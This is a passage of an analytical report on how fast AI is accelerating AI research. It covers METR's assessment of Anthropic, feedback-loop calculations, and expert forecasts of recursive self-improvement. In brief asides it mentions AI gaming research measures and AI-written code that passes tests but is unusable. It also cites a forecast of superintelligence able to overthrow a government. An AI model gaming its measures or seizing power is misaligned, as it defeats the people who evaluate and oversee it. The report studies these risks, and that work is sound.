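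TasteVal mainly tests how efficiently an AI chooses experiments, while Epoch AI's test requires a new idea. Epoch AI also set a high standard by choosing a method that had already succeeded, which most human researchers with the same budget might have failed to find. Still, the result matters if most progress comes from a few large advances, as Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, because an AI could then be excellent at choosing experiments while people still had to make those advances.

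### Counts of code

Laboratories can count what AI produces in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers added eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the early 2020s. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Tom's Hardware lists other figures from Anthropic. Claude writes over 80% of the code that the company merges into its software. In May 2026 it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers, which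 it published days after filing to go public.

The 52-fold figure is probably a poor guide to real training runs, because engineers have already spent years optimising their code. Code that passes a test may also be unusable. In a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automated tests.

Code counts can still help to estimate productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, in a Cobb–Douglas function that gives coding a weight of 40%, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa, and Anthropic itself doubts that each line is worth as much as before. If half the extra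 code were worthless, the same formula would give 4.5^0.4, or about 1.8.

### Researchers' productivity

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced software developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers felt that it had made them faster. AI tools were far weaker then than they are today, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between what developers felt and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

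In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. An initial look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

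Developers' surveys of their own staff have had further problems. Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

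Self-reported speed-ups can be ambiguous even when they are sincere. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation, under which Anthropic would be just as happy if every technical employee had no AI but did four hours of work in each hour, without tiring. This speed-up would apply to meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee could also report a fourfold gain after finishing one programming task in a quarter of the usual time, which would imply a much smaller gain across all their work.

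Experiments can avoid the problem of self-report. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. No group worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure AI's total benefit. But a feedback loop depends on how much each better model adds, which the pilot does measure directly, though only on one easily scored task.

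Companies also report how much of their research AI now does. Chan and colleagues mention that, as of September 2026, OpenAI's systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic reported that the share of work AI completed with only high-level supervision had reached 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no other help, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Most of any larger gain must come from work that people and AI share. The percentage could also rise because staff hand AI extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

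### From faster coding to faster progress

Speeding up one research task speeds up AI progress overall by much less. If a researcher spends four hours of a ten-hour day on coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 6.5 hours, so the researcher is only about 1.5 times as fast overall.

| What speeds up | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 hours become 30 minutes | 8 times |
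| All of the researcher's work | 10 hours become 6.5 | 1.54 times |
| Software research | square root of 1.54, if labour and computing power have equal weight | 1.24 times |
| Overall progress | average of 1.24 and 1, if software and chips contribute equally | 1.12 times |

The researcher in this example keeps doing the same mix of work, but researchers can gain more by choosing projects that need a lot of code, which now takes less time to write. They still need computing power for experiments, and faster software research doesn't make the number of chips grow faster.

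In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) runs this kind of calculation backwards, from overall progress to the speed of researchers. If the pace of overall progress has doubled and computing power is growing at its old pace, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. If software and chips contribute equally, it must have tripled, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and computing power have equal weight, researchers must then be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10.

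Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's answer depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight is a third, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about research budgets implies, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. A tenfold gain here also means that each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth more than ten times as many researchers.

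### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The doubling in Cotra's calculation comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the most direct evidence so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

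METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared the growth in scores from March 2024 to October 2025 with the growth since then.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
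| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year. According to Mowshowitz, adding the company's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, someone could still have argued that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged.

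METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of starting pace. If the index rose by 19 points in the past year, the ratio is 1.9 with a typical earlier rise of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 if that earlier rise should have been 13.6 points.

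METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part, in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised that possibility, suggesting that Mythos Preview's scores might reflect an unusually large model, in which case progress would slow again once training compute returned to its trend.

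METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. During the work, a METR staff member received a job offer from Anthropic, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict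 reviewed their contribution.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and Anthropic's own estimates were not far from METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

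The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, so a measurement of this kind can't reliably distinguish 1.9 from 2.

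### A doubled pace with a loop below its threshold

Two months before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of AI's feedback loop at about 0.6, below the 1 needed to sustain an acceleration.

They assume the returns to research are 1, so efficiency can triple in a year only if research effort also triples. Their threshold of 15% more research effort per index point implies that tripling efficiency adds about eight points, since 1.15^8 is about 3.1. AI that is eight points better must then triple research effort for the feedback loop to sustain that pace.

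Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over 16 points, which is only about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. A gain of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points. If the true gain was only twofold, the gain per point is 4.4% and the strength is 0.3. Both figures are the same if the fourfold gain is real but applies only to labour, and labour and computing power have equal weight in research effort.

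A loop of strength 0.5 can double the pace of efficiency growth because staff and chips are growing too. Suppose the returns to research are 1 and growth in staff and chips raises research effort by 20% a year. Without AI's help, efficiency also grows by 20% a year. With the loop, research effort grows by 20% plus half of efficiency's growth rate, and the two rates match at 40%, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Growth then stays at 40%, but it would gradually fall towards zero if staff and chips stopped growing.

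More generally, a loop of strength s eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − s).

| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps accelerating |

METR's central estimate fits this well. If AI alone made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and software previously contributed half of that progress, software progress is about 2.4 times as fast. That corresponds to a strength of just under 0.6, close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. However, the pace takes time to reach its long-run level, so a stronger loop, even one that had already crossed the threshold, could also have only doubled the pace after one year. The doubling therefore shows that AI's help is large, but not whether the loop can sustain an acceleration.

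Since the fourfold report, the staff's informal figure has tripled to about 12. If the index rose by eight points over that period, the gain was 15% per point, exactly at the threshold. If it rose by 12, the gain was under 10% per point. The fourfold and twelvefold figures are loose self-reports and may not measure the same thing, and allowing for scarce computing power would lower both estimates of the gain. The share of Anthropic's research that is automated also rose quickly over this period. Cunningham and colleagues did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

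METR's pilot with Fable 5 gives a separate check. A 1.8-fold speed-up would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were no more than about four index points apart. The pilot also measures human labour on one task, so the gain for research as a whole would be smaller. The evidence seems most consistent with a loop that was below its threshold in early 2026 and has since strengthened, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the loop has crossed that threshold.

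### Naam's case for doubt

In September 2026, Ramez Naam argued that the more than thirtyfold gap between benchmark horizons and real internal work is widening. If so, a rapid rise in benchmark scores may mostly reflect progress on benchmarks rather than on real work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Naam also tried to put Mythos Preview's index score on a public scale, and raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for its own benchmarks.

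Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, on which models had no outside tools, did not show the same acceleration, but it had too little early data for a firm conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

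Benchmark scores that overstate progress exaggerate an acceleration only if the overstatement grows. If scores always rise twice as fast as real ability, the error affects both periods equally and the ratio is still 1.9. But if scores overstated progress by 20% before October 2025 and by 60% afterwards, the true acceleration would be 1.9 × 1.2/1.6, or about 1.4. A widening gap of the kind Naam describes could have this effect, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that their link to wider ability is uncertain.

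However, besides the index, METR saw internal estimates of algorithmic progress and other evidence that readers can't see, and still judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Much of AI research consists of such tasks, so the software loop could strengthen even if AI remained disappointing at ordinary office work. Naam's case is strong against treating a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of dependable work, or a doubled index as a doubling in every kind of ability, but weaker against the narrower finding that AI is speeding up AI research.

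### Data that laboratories could release

Cunningham and colleagues list three unknowns that laboratories could do most to resolve: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research budgets are divided, and how much AI contributes to research. To measure AI's contribution, they suggest reporting the share of technical advances that AI produced. This would be more useful than AI's share of code or tasks, because a few advances may matter more than thousands of routine changes.

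How laboratories divide their budgets matters because the growth of research effort is calculated as an average of the growth in each input, weighted by spending. Suppose staff account for a third of spending and grow 2.5-fold a year, while computing power for experiments accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then triples each year. If efficiency also triples, the returns to research are 1. But laboratories now also use computing power to run AI researchers, and there are no public data on how much. If this takes 20% of spending and grows tenfold a year, with 30% going to staff and 50% to experiments, research effort grows 3.8-fold and the returns fall to about 0.8.

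Yearly figures for algorithmic efficiency and for spending on each input would probably resolve the most uncertainty. They would show whether software progress has accelerated and whether efficiency is growing faster than the effort behind it. Anthropic already has estimates of algorithmic progress, which were among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report the pace of progress, the extent of automation and the allocation of research spending, which would provide much of the same information.

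Even this series could not separate AI's contribution from the effects of other changes over the same period. To isolate it, a laboratory could extend METR's pilot to its own research by randomly giving some teams an older model for several weeks and comparing their results with those of other teams on the same computing budget. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the gain per index point was rising towards the threshold.

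## Expert judgement and its record

When models disagree, someone has to judge which to trust, and experts can consider factors that no model includes. Several groups have therefore asked people directly how likely an intelligence explosion is. The answers depend on how the question is worded and who agrees to respond. Many respondents also rely on the same few reports, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks.

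### METR's pilot study

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked 18 people about a sudden speed-up. Eight had experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other ten were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting but were not AI specialists.

The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean growth three times as fast.

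Both groups also estimated the chance of a speed-up assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. If such an AI has a 40% chance of arriving in time, these figures imply that the chance of a speed-up without it is about 1% for the superforecasters and about 20% for the experts. The experts apparently did not think a speed-up depended on AI reaching this level, although medians combine different people's answers and may not be consistent with each other.

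The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median expert gave a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold speed-up. METR calls the results suggestive because the sample was small, some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

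METR later found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which makes a threefold speed-up more plausible than it was in 2025 but does not settle the question. The finding covers one company, is based on index scores and uses a different baseline. Even doubling the pace of growth in effective compute would not be enough. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, the threshold is a millionfold increase in two years, and a doubled pace would give only a 10,000-fold increase. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so if the pace were double throughout 2027, it would have to be four times the old pace in 2028 to reach the threshold.

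### What the questions ask

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) is the largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. One question asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI, and over less than five years this feedback loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order ...".

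The median answer from 299 people was in the 41% to 60% band. Another 298 people gave a median 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. The shorter deadline explains some of the difference, and the word "could" in the first question may explain some too. Someone can accept that a feedback loop could speed up technology tenfold and still think it probably won't. The question also concerns technology in general, so a software intelligence explosion that barely affected other fields would not count.

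Both medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but forecasts of when AI will arrive were much less stable. According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 answers predate most of AI's contribution to research. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can favour that policy without expecting an intelligence explosion.

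The Forecasting Research Institute misread one of its own survey questions when it first reported that experts on its panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had predicted how their fellow panellists would judge progress, and the institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the others to call it rapid, would have given the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress.

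### Who answers

Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. If half the respondents agree with a statement, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. The real error is probably much smaller, but inviting more researchers would not remove it.

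Interviews have the same problem, though they reveal more about people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or recommendations, and most of the rest had written about self-improving AI or related subjects.

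Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Because of how the researchers recruited them, this shows strong concern among people close to the subject but doesn't establish that 80% of AI researchers agree. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected recursive self-improvement, but participants in 16 interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas.

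Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, while one university participant said that raising such subjects at a university meant being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

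Company researchers deserve to be taken seriously partly because they have seen the pace of progress from inside. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academic culture rewards criticism. The interviews can't separate these explanations. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture around the San Francisco laboratories amplifies any concern about AI, and recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted.

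### Clark, Patel and Erdil

Individual forecasts that come with reasoning are easier to assess than a median forecast. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his forecast in May 2026 in the newsletter *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel followed in November with *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind debated Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

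| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement | at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
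| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different events. Someone could accept Clark's 60% for automated research, give it a one-in-three chance of leading to an explosion in time, and arrive at Erdil's 20%. Summaries can also change the event being forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) said Clark had forecast a model that fully trains its successor, which is a stronger claim than a model that could plausibly do so.

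Clark relies mainly on public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where AI refines small language models, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions refined by human researchers. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks most progress comes from the routine work of enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it. That view is hard to reconcile with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a few large advances produced most of the algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023. Clark's forecast is easier to defend if it means that AI will build a somewhat better successor than if it means that AI will keep up the historical pace of progress without people.

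Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason he changed his mind. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has not invented new theories. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a method works.

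One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is defining a measure that AI cannot game. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He added that better learning methods tend to be useful well beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation and later used it to generate images.

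Patel and Erdil disagree about whether automated research could produce many years of progress from a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Patel expects one year of automated research to bring as much progress as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Erdil, who co-wrote the main estimates of returns to software research, thinks the evidence is too weak to be highly confident that the feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years.

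The mathematical results do little to settle this. They are good evidence that AI can solve hard, well-defined problems, but checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a training method can take a great deal. A more relevant study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without experts from other fields. This makes a fixed supply of real-world data look like less of an obstacle, but does not show how far research could go without more chips.

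### Forecasts based on the same evidence

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier within about two weeks. Mowshowitz attributes many of these revisions to METR's report on Anthropic. Patel cites that report and the 26% figure for automated research at Anthropic that Chan and colleagues used in their warning. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who argued for gradual change in 2018, now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development.

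If METR's estimate is too high, forecasts that rely on it are likely to be too aggressive. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that a company about to go public benefits from appearing to accelerate.

A formula from statistics shows how much shared evidence matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average forecast is as reliable as that of

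n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2. A survey of more people who have read the same reports therefore adds little, and a new measurement from a different laboratory could be worth more.

### Scoring forecasts before a takeoff

Forecasters also make short-term predictions, which can be checked before a takeoff. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the best score on a benchmark of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. A reader noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while four earlier models had together solved three,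 so the improvement was less dramatic than the percentages suggest.

The same panel may have been too cautious again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the institute, gives median dates of 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR's November horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability could already correspond to almost seven hours at 80%.

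Some expectations have been too high. Clark cited Ajeya Cotra's view that it was not unreasonable to expect AI systems to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. Reaching that from 27 hours would require the time horizon to double almost twice in about six weeks. Forecasters can also be right about benchmarks but wrong about their effects. About half of a survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI later scored, concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned matters such as revenue, cyberattacks and public opinion.

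The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Erdil's 20% forecast scores 0.04 if no explosion happens before 2029 and 0.64 if one does. A forecast of 50%, slightly below Kokotajlo's, scores 0.25 either way.

One outcome can't establish who has the better judgement. Erdil's forecast implies an 80% chance that 2028 passes without an explosion, and the other forecast implies 50%. If 2028 does pass without one, someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should put only 62% on Erdil's. Ten independent questions that separated the two equally well, and all favoured Erdil, would raise the odds to about 110 to 1.

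The questions must be ones on which the forecasters disagree. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so success on either task would not count against his forecast. A better test of their disagreement would be how fast algorithmic efficiency grows at a laboratory whose computing power for experiments has barely increased.

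Forecasters can also state in advance what should follow from a particular measurement. Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold can be checked this way. If a laboratory measured gains well above 15% per index point for a year, and its software progress did not accelerate after allowing for changes in staff and chips, the model or its estimates would be wrong. METR's question about month-long projects works similarly, but nobody can score the answers unless AI passes that test. Christiano's forecast assumes that nobody slows development, so a pause would leave it untested.
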